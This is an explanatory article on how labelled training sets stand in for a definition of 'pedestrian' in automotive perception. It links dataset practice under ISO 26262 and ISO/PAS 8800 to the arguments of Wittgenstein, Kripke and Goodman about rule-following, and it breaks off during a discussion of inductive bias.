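# Defining "Pedestrian" by Labelled Examples: Training Sets, Ostensive Definition and the Rule-Following Problem

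## How a set of labelled images comes to stand in for a definition

Pedestrian detection is a computer vision task in which a program takes a picture, usually from a camera on a car, and reports where there are people in it. Carmakers use such programs for automatic emergency braking and automated driving. Their makers don't write a rule for what a pedestrian is. They collect a finite number of images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and train a model on the result. The trained model then runs on roads full of people and objects that nobody marked. Safety engineers have worried since at least the early 2010s about whether the marked images settle which of these are pedestrians. Philosophers of language had already been arguing for decades about the closely related question of how a handful of examples can teach anyone what a word means.

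### How a pedestrian detector is made

Engineers train the model on marked images, called a labelled training set, and call the finished model a detector. They start with a list of what to collect. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a guide from engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes two sorts of entry on such lists. Some concern the marks, such as how many different objects the set must contain or whether annotators should record when an object is partly hidden. Others concern the recording conditions, such as country, weather and time of day. Cars then drive around recording, and software picks out scenes on the list that the set still lacks.

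Annotators draw a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object of interest in the chosen images and add a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car". They follow labelling instructions that describe and illustrate what to mark. Some projects also require the object's exact outline or its velocity. In many projects a model now draws the first version and people correct it. Abbaspour and colleagues report that one such tool reduced manual effort by 33 to 36%. So some labels that enter the training set as human judgements are model predictions that a person decided to leave unchanged.

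The makers train the model on most of the labelled images and hold the rest back. The model is a mathematical function that turns the pixel values of an image into a set of boxes with class labels, and it has a very large number of adjustable parameters. A training program runs the model on an image, computes a single number for how far its boxes and labels are from the annotators', and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that number. After many passes through the images, the mismatch is small. The makers divide the held-back images into a development set, which they use to settle choices such as how long to train, and a test set, which they save for the end. The test images played no part in the model's training, so its score on them serves as an estimate of how it will do on the road.

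That estimate is reliable only if the test images are new. Consecutive frames of a video are almost identical, so a test frame whose neighbour is in the training set inflates the score. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of two public driving datasets in which the same places appeared in both training and testing; performance dropped significantly when the researchers separated the places. Even a test on new images measures agreement with annotators. The same sort of people, following the same instructions, label the training and test images, and the detector scores well when its boxes match theirs. No one compares the detector with a definition of "pedestrian" that is independent of the annotators' labelling.

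After a detector is released, engineers pick out its mistakes on the road, send the images back to annotators and retrain it, in a loop that the industry calls a data flywheel. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla's had taken in over 9 billion miles of driving by early 2026.

### What a specification does

Safety engineering traditionally starts instead with a written specification of what a component must do. Engineers then build the component and judge its behaviour against the specification. ISO 26262, published in November 2011, is the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning safety from malfunctions. It arranges the work in a V, in which engineers move down the left side from goals to code, then up the right side from tests of single modules to tests of the whole vehicle.

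*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, takes as an example the goal that an emergency brake must never come on unintentionally. "Unintentionally" is too vague to test, so engineers turn the goal into a requirement that the brake stay off whenever the system detects no obstacle. The goal, the requirement, the software design and the code form layers, each the specification for the next. At every step somebody checks that the lower layer only fills in detail, without adding behaviour or contradicting the layers above. If all the checks succeed, an engineer can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it is meant to prevent.

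The checks work only where the specification determines an output. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states this formally. A component computes a function F from inputs to outputs. A specification consists of a condition on inputs and a condition on input-output pairs. F satisfies the specification if, for every input I that meets the first condition, the pair (I, F(I)) meets the second. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input that meets the first condition, while a partial one allows several for some of them. Either kind can cover infinitely many cases in a finite text, which makes it useful for safety because a car will encounter inputs that no engineer tried.

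Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much the lack of a specification limits verification and testing. They reviewed the 83 software methods listed in ISO 26262 and weighted those for verification and testing by how strongly the standard recommends them. Without a specification, about half of the methods of each kind still apply, provided engineers can understand the model's inner workings. With a specification but a model they can't understand, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has neither a specification nor inner workings that engineers can understand.

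### Examples in place of a specification

Spanfelner and colleagues saw early that camera-based driver assistance breaks this chain. As an example of an ordinary flaw, they describe an airbag whose designers had equated an accident with acceleration above a certain threshold. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag went off and caused an accident, which led to a court case. The rule was too simple, but it assigned an output to every acceleration, so someone could have worked out beforehand which other events would set off the airbag.

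In object recognition, nobody can describe all existing objects, so developers supply samples with their classifications, perhaps thousands of hours of recorded driving, and an algorithm generalises from them. The samples specify no output for scenes outside them. As far as the software engineer can tell, any program that handles the samples correctly is correct. Engineers can confirm that every artificial neuron works as it should without learning anything about whether the system meets its safety goal. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a graph in which a straight line passes acceptably close to sample points taken from a sine curve. No adjustment of the line's parameters will turn it into a sine curve.

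Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that using a training set in place of a specification violates an assumption of the standard. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have fully specified a component's behaviour, so that they can verify each refinement against its specification, but a training set is "necessarily incomplete". Training cannot double as verification either, because the trained model is bound to fit the training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so the fit is no independent check. They also see a deeper problem, which is that perceiving the surroundings may be "inherently unspecifiable". Recognising a pedestrian may have no complete specification, because pedestrians are a human category, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest.

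Salay and colleagues credit the deeper point to Spanfelner and colleagues, but the two claims differ slightly. The earlier paper uses "underspecified" (in a different sense from the one machine-learning researchers later gave it) to describe a situation in which every object has a correct classification but the developers have only samples. The later paper's "unspecifiable" means that no set of conditions would capture the category, however long the developers worked. If the earlier description is right, the labels are an incomplete record of classifications that were already settled, whereas the later one leaves room for doubt about whether they were settled.

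*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition of "pedestrian". Merriam-Webster's definition, a person going on foot, leaves out wheelchair users. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads only to "human", and each further definition relies on another word that needs defining. The white paper acknowledges that all non-mathematical definitions have this problem, but it is worse here because "human" is so far removed from a grid of pixel values. Data may therefore sometimes be the only way to specify the intended function, and engineers must treat the dataset as part of the system's specification and hold it to the same standards of correctness and completeness.

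Salay and Czarnecki wrote in 2018 that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a dataset can be part of a specification without completing it. Salay and Czarnecki also recommend that engineers use a rule where one is sufficient. A programmer can implement "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with radar or laser ranging, and a system that meets this requirement will also detect pedestrians within that range. A requirement has to mention pedestrians when, for instance, a car is certain to hit one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person.

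### Datasets in the newer standards

The automotive standards now cover training data, which they were once criticised for leaving out. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 to components that use AI. It has an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and a clause on data, which sets out a life cycle for datasets from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance.

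Under this scheme engineers write requirements for the dataset much as they once did for code. They begin with safety requirements for the AI component. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they derive these from sources such as the functional requirements, the definition of the input space and shortcomings found in operation. Then they map each safety requirement onto the data. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car that fails to anticipate pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles because nobody had specified that hidden areas can contain pedestrians. One measure against this is to require labelled occluded areas in the training data.

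The meaning of "completeness" has changed. Salay and colleagues called every training set incomplete because it holds only some of the possible inputs. In ISO/PAS 8800, as Abbaspour and colleagues present it, a dataset is complete if it covers the *defined* input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. A set without night images is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night. A company can aim for this kind of completeness, and checking for it would catch many real failures.

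Covering the input space depends on someone having drawn its boundary. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can do this without error, because anything physically possible can happen on a road, but that engineers still need a finite description. Even complete coverage would not define the class. A requirement to include pedestrians at night assumes that "pedestrian" is already defined. Dataset makers can use it to choose which scenes to photograph, but the annotators and their instructions still determine who in those scenes counts as a pedestrian.

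The document's introduction says that the range of applications and the pace of change rule out detailed requirements, so it offers principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO listed the text for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a full international standard, which will define the vocabulary. ISO has also planned a part on general requirements, which later parts can refine for machine learning. None of these parts has been published, so the 2024 text remains the reference on datasets.

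### Three kinds of definition

Philosophers distinguish intensional, extensional and ostensive definitions. An intensional definition states the conditions a thing must meet, as in "a bachelor is an unmarried man." An extensional definition lists every member of the class, as when someone explains "the countries of the European Union" by naming them all. In an ostensive definition, the teacher points to some examples and leaves the learner to generalize from them, which is how most children learn "dog." All three are meant to specify the word's extension, which is everything the word correctly applies to, seen or unseen.

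People who define a word by stating conditions often rely on examples. In one story, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes plucked a chicken and announced that it was Plato's man. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition, because he already knew that the chicken was not human. The white paper's discussion of wheelchair users follows the same pattern, judging the dictionary entry by cases already taken as certain.

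A training set is an ostensive definition of "pedestrian". It states no conditions, but labels some pedestrians and many things that are not pedestrians, and leaves the learner to classify the rest. For the photographs themselves the labels are also an extensional definition, since the boxes mark every pedestrian in them, apart from annotators' slips. An extensional definition of "pedestrian" in general would have to list everyone who will ever step off a kerb, and even 9 billion miles of recorded driving includes only some of them. A learner could simply look cases up in a full list, but what it makes of a training set depends on how it generalizes from the examples.

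### Six labelled objects

As a simplified example, suppose that objects are described by only four yes/no features: whether they are human-shaped, living, upright and on foot. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, in that order, 1111 describes someone out walking. Annotators have labelled six objects.

| Object | Human-shaped | Living | Upright | On foot | Description | Pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
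| Walker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1111 | yes |
| Wheelchair user | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1100 | yes |
| Mannequin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1010 | no |
| Lamp post | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0010 | no |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0101 | no |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | no |

Salay and Czarnecki raise both the wheelchair user, a case against relying on the dictionary definition, and the mannequin, a case against relying on appearance alone. Four features allow sixteen descriptions, ten of which have no label. Two of these are 1101, which fits a person crawling across the road, and 1110, which fits a person standing on a moving skateboard. This small example gives the detector its features, whereas a real detector receives pixels and would have to work out from them, among other things, whether something is living. Real objects also differ in far more than four ways, so the unlabelled share of the possibilities is much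 larger than ten in sixteen.

In the case of the skateboarder, the class the makers meant may differ from the class the detector learned, even if the detector scores perfectly on the six labelled objects. What the makers meant depends on facts about them, such as what they had in mind, what they wrote in the labelling instructions and how they would answer if asked. The class the detector learned depends on how it behaves, which anyone can check by running it on 1110.

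On the road, the class a detector has learned can differ from the one its makers intended. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from ISO 21448, a companion standard about hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. In the example, detection algorithms ignore a skateboarder who is moving faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. The makers presumably wanted the car to notice anyone in its path, but the detector had learned a class with something like a speed limit, even though every label in the training set could have been right. In other cases, the makers may never have considered the matter. If nobody has decided whether a person crawling is a pedestrian, the detector will still produce an output for 1101, but it is not obvious what would make that output correct or mistaken.

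## The sceptical view: no finite set of examples fixes the next case

The six labels alone don't make the output for a person crawling correct or mistaken, because more than one class fits them. One class contains everything that is both living and human-shaped, so it includes the person crawling and the skateboarder. Another contains only those living, human-shaped things that are either both upright and on foot or neither. It includes the walker, who is both, and the wheelchair user, who is neither. Both classes exclude the mannequin, the lamp post, the dog and the car, since each lacks life or human shape. But the second class also excludes the person crawling, who is on foot but not upright, and the skateboarder, who is upright but not on foot.

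An unseen case is an object or situation that no labelled example covers. A rival extension is a class that agrees with every label given so far but differs from the intended class on some unseen case. Annotators could rule out the odd class above by labelling the skateboarder a pedestrian, but a class that includes the skateboarder and excludes the person crawling would still fit the labels. Real objects differ in so many ways that annotators would never finish labelling.

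Ludwig Wittgenstein, Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke each made a sceptical argument about what a finite set of examples can establish. Their arguments carry over to machine learning with little change, because a model learns from a training set almost entirely by example.

### What a box points at

In section 28 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein considers a teacher who defines the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying that this is called "two". He thinks the definition is perfectly exact, yet the listener may suppose that "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. If the teacher wanted to name the group, the listener might instead hear a numeral. Someone might even take a person's name for the name of a colour or a point of the compass. A listener can always understand the teacher's pointing in more than one way.

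An annotator who draws a bounding box is pointing at a patch of pixels. If the box surrounds a man in a red coat carrying a bag across the road, its pixels show the man, his coat, the bag, a strip of tarmac and his shadow. The same box could equally well teach "coat", "red" or "somebody carrying something". Drawing the man's exact outline removes the tarmac and the shadow, but the outline still encloses a man, a coat and a posture. Wittgenstein had noticed the difficulty by Christmas Day 1929. In a remark that Alexander Miller quotes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, he told the philosopher Friedrich Waismann that if he called a chair Jacob, it would be unclear whether he had named the chair or its shape.

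More boxes rule out some misreadings. A second man, in a blue coat, rules out "red", and a woman with empty hands rules out "somebody carrying something". But Wittgenstein's discussion of colour samples shows why variety can't rule out every misreading. He asks what shape a sample of green should have. If it is rectangular, the pupil may take it for a sample of green rectangles. If it is irregular, the pupil may use it as a sample of irregularity. Datasets have a similar problem. If every labelled pedestrian is standing, the examples also have tall, narrow boxes in common. Adding people who sit or bend fixes that, but every photograph may still be taken from windscreen height.

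Negative examples have the same limits. Wittgenstein asks whether someone could define "red" by pointing at something that isn't red. He doesn't treat the method's ambiguity as an objection, since a listener can misunderstand any definition. The "no" label on the mannequin excludes something, but a learner could think the reason is that the mannequin is lifeless, motionless or made of plastic.

The teacher might add a word and say "this *number* is called two". That works for a listener who already knows what a number is. For anyone else, the teacher must explain "number" in further words, and these explanations have to stop somewhere. Wittgenstein compares denying that there is a last definition to denying that a road has a last house because someone can always build another. The last definition has no further words to explain it, and a listener can misunderstand it too.

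Another reply is that what matters is the aspect the person pointing has in mind. In section 33, Wittgenstein asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour, and to say what they did differently each time. People tend to answer that they concentrated on different things. He grants that they often do something distinctive, such as following the outline with their eyes or putting up a hand to hide the colour. But no single thing happens every time, and a listener could make the same eye movements and have the same feelings while applying the word "circle" to quite different things. Whether somebody pointed to the shape depends on what came before and after, much as moving a piece of wood counts as a chess move only within a game. An annotator's concentration is even less likely to help, since the training program receives only the corners of a rectangle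 and a class name.

In one respect a detector is better placed than the man with the nuts. Wittgenstein remarks that showing someone a chess piece and saying "this is the king" explains its use only if the learner already has a place ready for it, perhaps from knowing other board games. The makers of a detector build such a place in advance. Its output has to be a rectangle with a name from a fixed list, so it can't treat "pedestrian" as a numeral or a point of the compass. But the makers don't specify which features of a patch of pixels make the name correct. Wittgenstein says that how someone takes a definition shows in how he goes on to use the word, and a detector's use of the word is its behaviour on new images.

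### The pupil who adds 2

In section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher has trained a pupil to write out number series on command, and there is no confusion about what kind of thing the teacher means. At the order "+1" the pupil writes the natural numbers, and at "+n" he writes 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on. He has done well in exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

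The teacher protests, but the pupil thinks he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples is useless, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares the pupil with someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

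The teacher will want to say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein asks what this meaning consisted in. The teacher presumably didn't think of 1002 when he gave the order, or of writing 100036 after 100034. He might answer that he meant the pupil to write the next number but one each time, and that all these steps follow from that. But this only puts the order in other words, and he and the pupil disagree about what follows from those words at 1000. Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher already knew the answer, but takes this to mean that he would have said 1002 if someone had asked, just as a man can truthfully say he would have jumped in if his friend had fallen into the water. He rejects the picture in which the teacher's mind flew ahead and took every step before anyone wrote it down. He says it would be nearer the truth to think of a new decision at each step.

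The same problem can arise for a video-based pedestrian detector if no labelled person in its training set moves faster than 8 km/h. A detector that marks only people moving at or below that speed would match every label, just as the pupil's answers match every sum up to 1000. It would miss the fast skateboarder that ISO 21448 gives as an example. Running the old clips through the detector again would not help, because it already handles them as the annotators did.

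The makers of the training set would say they meant anybody in the road, at any speed. In the sense Wittgenstein allows, this is probably true, since they would have said yes at once if someone had asked them about skateboarders. But they might have hesitated over a person crawling or a child sitting in a toy car, or disagreed with each other. If so, they had no ready answer that could count as what they meant.

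In section 201 Wittgenstein states the problem as a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule". Any action can be made to accord or conflict with the rule by choosing a suitable interpretation, so it no longer means anything to speak of accord or conflict. For labels, this is worse than ordinary uncertainty, because an engineer who is unsure whether a detector misclassified a skateboarder still assumes that there is a correct answer. If every output accords with the labels on some reading of them, the labels can't make any output an error.

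Wittgenstein did not accept this conclusion. Later in the same section he calls it a misunderstanding, which arises from giving one interpretation after another as though each might be the last. He says a little earlier that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets", so adding more interpretations brings nobody closer to an answer. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that shows in what people call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. He adds that following a rule is a practice.

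### Quus

Kripke, an American philosopher, made the paradox famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he described the book as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" and admitted that Wittgenstein would probably not have approved of many of its formulations.

The argument starts from the fact that anyone who can add has done only finitely many sums. Miller calls the speaker Jones. Suppose that every number Jones has ever added was smaller than 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. Now a sceptic suggests that when she used the plus sign in the past, it stood for a different function, which Kripke calls quus and writes ⊕:

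x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Both functions give 50 for 20 and 30, and they agree on every other sum Jones has done. For 68 and 57 the second line applies, because neither number is less than 57, and the answer is 5. So the sceptic says that if Jones means to go on using the sign as she always has, she should answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia separates two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because it is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is correct as an answer to the question Jones heard only if the plus sign, as she uses it, stands for addition. The sceptic also allows her perfect recall of everything she ever did and thought. Kripke grants that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and he asks which fact that is.

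An answer has to meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the extensionality condition and the normativity condition. Under the extensionality condition, the fact must distinguish addition from all its rivals, so that the triple (68, 57, 125) is in the extension of the plus sign and (68, 57, 5) is not. Under the normativity condition, the fact must show why Jones is justified in answering 125, and so why she ought to give that answer if she wants to be faithful to what she meant. Explaining why she *will* say 125 is not enough, because people also make systematic mistakes.

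Philosophers disagree about how much to read into this "ought". Some think that meaning something by a word creates a real obligation. Others think that Kripke is asking for reasons that the speaker herself could give. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) gives a more modest reading, on which a meaningful word has conditions of correct use, and any account of what gives the word its meaning must let us derive those conditions. Explaining a detector's behaviour does not meet even this modest requirement. An engineer who finds that a detector ignores skateboarders because the training data contained no fast-moving people can predict that it will do so again, but she can't conclude that it is wrong unless she knows what the class was supposed to contain.

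The argument does not depend on numbers. Boghossian points out that if someone means horse by "horse", infinitely many truths follow about how the word applies. It applies to horses in Imperial Armenia and on Alpha Centauri, and never to cows. The same holds for "pedestrian". The odd class from the six-object table can play the part of quus. Its members, quedestrians, are human-shaped and living, and either both upright and on foot or neither upright nor on foot. All six labels are correct if "pedestrian" means quedestrian. The makers say that they meant pedestrians, and that skateboarders obviously count. The sceptic suggests that they meant quedestrians and are now mistaken about skateboarders, and asks what fact about them at the time of labelling proves otherwise.

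Jones will first object that nobody learns to add from a list of examples, and that she learned a general rule that covers every number. Kripke takes this objection seriously, and has the speaker say that the directions are "engraved on my mind as on a slate". *The meaning paradox* (2020), a course handout that follows his text page by page, describes such a rule using marbles. To add two numbers, Jones counts out two heaps, pushes them together and counts the result. With heaps of 68 and 57 this gives 125, which seems to rule out quus. But Jones has also counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant an operation that agrees with counting as long as each of the original heaps has fewer than 57 marbles, and gives 5 for any other combined heap. If she replies that she meant the result to be independent of where the marbles came from, the sceptic reinterprets "independent" in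 the same way.

Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* lists a similar suggestion, that Jones means addition because she has always used the schoolbook method of adding in columns and carrying. This fails too, because she has carried only finitely many digits. Dataset makers who say they had the rule "mark every living person in the road" in mind face the same problem. They have applied "person" to only finitely many things, and some class that leaves out skateboarders matches all those applications. Even if the white paper's chain of definitions, from "pedestrian" to "person" to "human", came to an end, Kripke's argument would still apply, since people would have used the last word only finitely often.

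A nonverbal experience doesn't settle the next case either. Jones might have an experience as distinctive as a headache when she thinks of adding, but nothing in it leads from 68 and 57 to 125. Likewise, an annotator may picture a typical pedestrian, but the picture doesn't settle how far a skateboarder can differ from it and still count as a pedestrian.

Kripke argues that we can't conclude that Jones meant plus just because plus is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses when there is a fact for them to be about, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what Jones meant, and simplicity can't create one.

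Jones could insist that meaning addition is a state of its own kind, neither a feeling nor a habit, that nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke finds this mysterious, because a state of a finite mind would somehow have to cover infinitely many sums already. She could say instead that she grasps an abstract object, such as one of the senses that the logician Gottlob Frege thought words express, and that this object by its nature determines every sum. The sceptic then asks what makes it true that she grasped that object and not the one that goes with quus. Kripke spends more effort on the proposal that whatever Jones is disposed to answer fixes what she means, but he rejects that too. This proposal would apply directly to a trained detector.

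The argument so far concerns what Jones meant in the past. But the present soon becomes the past, so if no fact about her settled what she meant then, none settles what she means now. Kripke writes that the idea of meaning "vanishes into thin air". He calls this conclusion insane and intolerable, and offers a response that relies on a community of speakers.

Kripke's argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as his case against each candidate. Boghossian reviewed the literature seven years later and favoured the candidate Kripke had found mysterious, that meanings are real and can't be reduced to anything else. That may well be right about people, but it gives little help to anyone judging a detector. An irreducible mental state isn't recorded in the dataset, and an auditor can only go by what the makers tell her about it.

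### Grue

Goodman, another American philosopher, had published his own puzzle decades earlier, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if somebody examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing does not have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it was examined before t, also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation predicts that an emerald first dug up after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

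Most people's first objection is that "grue" is an artificial word, because its definition mentions a time and "green" has nothing to do with times. Goodman's answer uses a second invented word. A thing is bleen if somebody examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. The four possibilities look like this:

| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
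|---|---|---|
| **Green thing** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue thing** | bleen | grue |

People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" and had never heard of green would learn that a thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not examined before t and is bleen. To them, "green" would be the artificial word, because its definition mentions a time. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so the objection that the definition of "grue" mentions a time counts against it only for someone who has already chosen to start from "green" and "blue".

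Kripke's sceptic can use the same material. *The meaning paradox* describes a hypothetical person who tries to answer the sceptic by saying that grue isn't really a colour. The sceptic then questions the word "colour" too, and suggests that all this person's experiences were of "schmolour".

A Goodman-style rival to "pedestrian" can be made by swapping people and mannequins. Something is a "persequin" if it is a living person the annotators examine before they stop work, or a mannequin they don't. Of the six labelled objects, the walker and the wheelchair user are persequins. The lamp post, the dog and the car are not, and neither is the mannequin, because the annotators examined it. The labels are therefore all correct for persequins. But a detector that had learned this class would make its car brake for unexamined mannequins and drive on towards unexamined people. The rival can't be rejected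 just because its definition mentions the annotators, since "living person" can be defined in the same way. If a "mannerson" is an examined mannequin or an unexamined living person, then a living person is an examined persequin or an unexamined mannerson.

This class is within reach of a detector, even though it receives pixels and not dates, because a new photograph practically never matches an old one pixel for pixel. A function of pixels can therefore give the annotators' answers on every training image and swap people with mannequins on all other images. A test on held-back images would rule it out immediately, but the sceptic then proposes a function that starts swapping only after the last test image. Each new test eliminates the rivals that go wrong on the images it contains, but there are always others that go wrong on later images.

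### What each argument puts in doubt

Kripke pointed out the similarity between his sceptic's argument and Goodman's, and *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* objects that, with so many analogies to earlier philosophers, it is hard to see what was original in the argument. The examples are alike, and grue can serve in both arguments, but the questions are different. *Meaning and Rule-Following*, a set of teaching notes, first asks what makes the inference to green emeralds good and the inference to grue emeralds bad, then asks whether you can be sure that by "green" you mean green and not grue.

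Goodman takes the meanings of words for granted and asks why the emeralds already examined support one prediction about the next emerald and not the other. Everybody knows what it would be for that emerald to be green, and digging it up will settle whether it is. Kripke takes the facts about the world for granted, including the fact that 68 and 57 make 125, and asks what makes a sign stand for one function and not another, which no such observation could settle.

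Suppose the makers of a dataset have a definite class in mind, and a contractor has to train a detector from their labels. The contractor faces Goodman's problem, because the labels fit many other classes as well. He can get more evidence by asking the makers whether skateboarders count, but the makers have no one else to ask. If they look at a picture of a skateboarder and say that of course it is a pedestrian, Kripke's question is whether they are reporting what they meant all along or deciding it now.

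This bears on the difference between safety engineers' two descriptions of training data. Spanfelner and colleagues put developers in the contractor's position, where every object has a correct classification but the developers have only samples to go on. Goodman's argument makes it harder to work out the correct classifications from the samples, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether they exist. Kripke's argument does, unless the developers can say what fixed them other than the samples. Wittgenstein's remarks on pointing concern an earlier stage, since a learner who hasn't grasped what kind of thing the teacher is naming can't treat the boxes as examples of anything.

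Philosophers still dispute whether Kripke's question is about knowledge as well as meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the challenge to be metaphysical. The sceptic allows Jones perfect access to everything she has ever done and thought, so if she still can't find the fact, there is no such fact. Most commentators follow Boghossian in reading it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Hannah Ginsborg defended an epistemological reading in 2018 and again in 2024, and that Miller published a response in 2024. Kripke's wording gives some support to both sides, because he asks for a fact but also asks how Jones is *justified*, and says that without an answer her reply would be a leap in the dark. If the sceptic wins on the metaphysical reading, there was never a truth about whether the skateboarder belonged to the dataset makers' class. If he wins only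 on the question of knowledge, there may have been a truth, but the makers can't justify their verdict by appealing to it.

### Why this is not vagueness

The word "pedestrian" is vague. People who know the word and can see the object clearly still hesitate over borderline cases, such as a woman stepping out of a taxi or a boy with one foot on a scooter and the other on the ground. Such cases are often the first that come to mind when people hear these arguments applied to pedestrians.

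Addition isn't vague, since no pair of whole numbers has a borderline sum, yet Kripke could still construct a rival to it. His sceptic's answer of 5 isn't a borderline case of 125, and Wittgenstein's pupil writes 1004 without hesitation. The rivals to "pedestrian" also go wrong in clear cases. Persequins exclude everyone the annotators never examined, including a man walking across an empty road at noon. So a company that removed every borderline case from its class would be just as exposed to the sceptic's argument.

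In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein accepts that words can be vague. He says that the word "game" has no sharp boundary because nobody has drawn one. People can draw one for a special purpose, but they don't need it to use the word. "Stand roughly there" is a good instruction, and a blurred photograph is sometimes what one wants. If somebody did draw a sharp line around the word, Wittgenstein could not accept it as the line he had always had in mind, because he never had one.

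Labelling instructions draw such lines. A company may decide that the boy with the scooter counts as a pedestrian while he is pushing it and as a rider once both feet are on it. The company makes this decision for a purpose, and it would be odd to ask whether it had discovered the true edge of the concept. The decision reduces the vagueness but doesn't rule out rival extensions, because the annotators have applied "pushing" to finitely many boys, and the sceptic can treat that word as he treated "count".

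The person crawling may be different from both. Wittgenstein imagines a chair that disappears when he goes to fetch it, comes back so that he can touch it, and then seems to disappear again. Nobody has rules ready for whether to call this a chair, and nobody misses them. Such cases haven't come up, so people don't hesitate over them as they do over the boy on the scooter. When one does come up in a photograph, the annotator's decision about it helps define the class.

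Wittgenstein also thought that only some doubts were worth answering. Someone can ask whether to go the way a signpost's finger points or the opposite way. He says that a signpost sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes doesn't, and that this is an empirical matter, no longer a philosophical one. An explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would occur without it, not every one a person can imagine. No human annotator would take "pedestrian" to mean persequin. A detector hasn't had a human upbringing, so the misunderstandings it is liable to depend on how it was built and trained. Engineers already plan for one of these, the class with a speed limit, as a hazard.

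## The view that the learner's built-in preferences fix the class

The arguments about quus and grue show that any set of labels fits many classes, yet learners still classify new cases. A child who has met five dogs either calls the next animal a dog or doesn't, and a detector faced with a skateboarder either draws a box or doesn't. Something besides the labels must account for this. Machine-learning researchers call it inductive bias, meaning whatever, other than the labels, makes a learner prefer one class to another. "Prefer" here means only that the learner ends up with one class when others would have fitted the labels as well.

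This suggests an answer to the sceptics. Perhaps the labels don't have to fix a class alone, because labels and bias fix one together.

### Why a learner needs a preference

In his 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias can't classify anything new. For example, suppose a learner given the six labelled objects considers every possible class and rejects only those that contradict a label. A class may include or leave out each of the ten unlabelled descriptions, so 2^10, or 1,024, classes fit all the labels.

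For every fitting class that includes 1110, the person on a moving skateboard, there is another that differs only in leaving it out, so exactly 512 of the 1,024 fitting classes include it. The same is true of the person crawling and the other eight unlabelled descriptions. If the learner decided each case by a vote among the fitting classes, every vote would be a tie, so it could classify only the descriptions already labelled. Labelling the skateboarder would remove half of the classes, but exactly 256 of the remaining 512 would still include the person crawling.

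Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general formula. If there are n possible inputs, k possible answers and m labelled inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the labels, and k^(n−m−1) of those give any particular answer to a given unseen input. With n = 16, k = 2 and m = 6, these numbers are 1,024 and 512.

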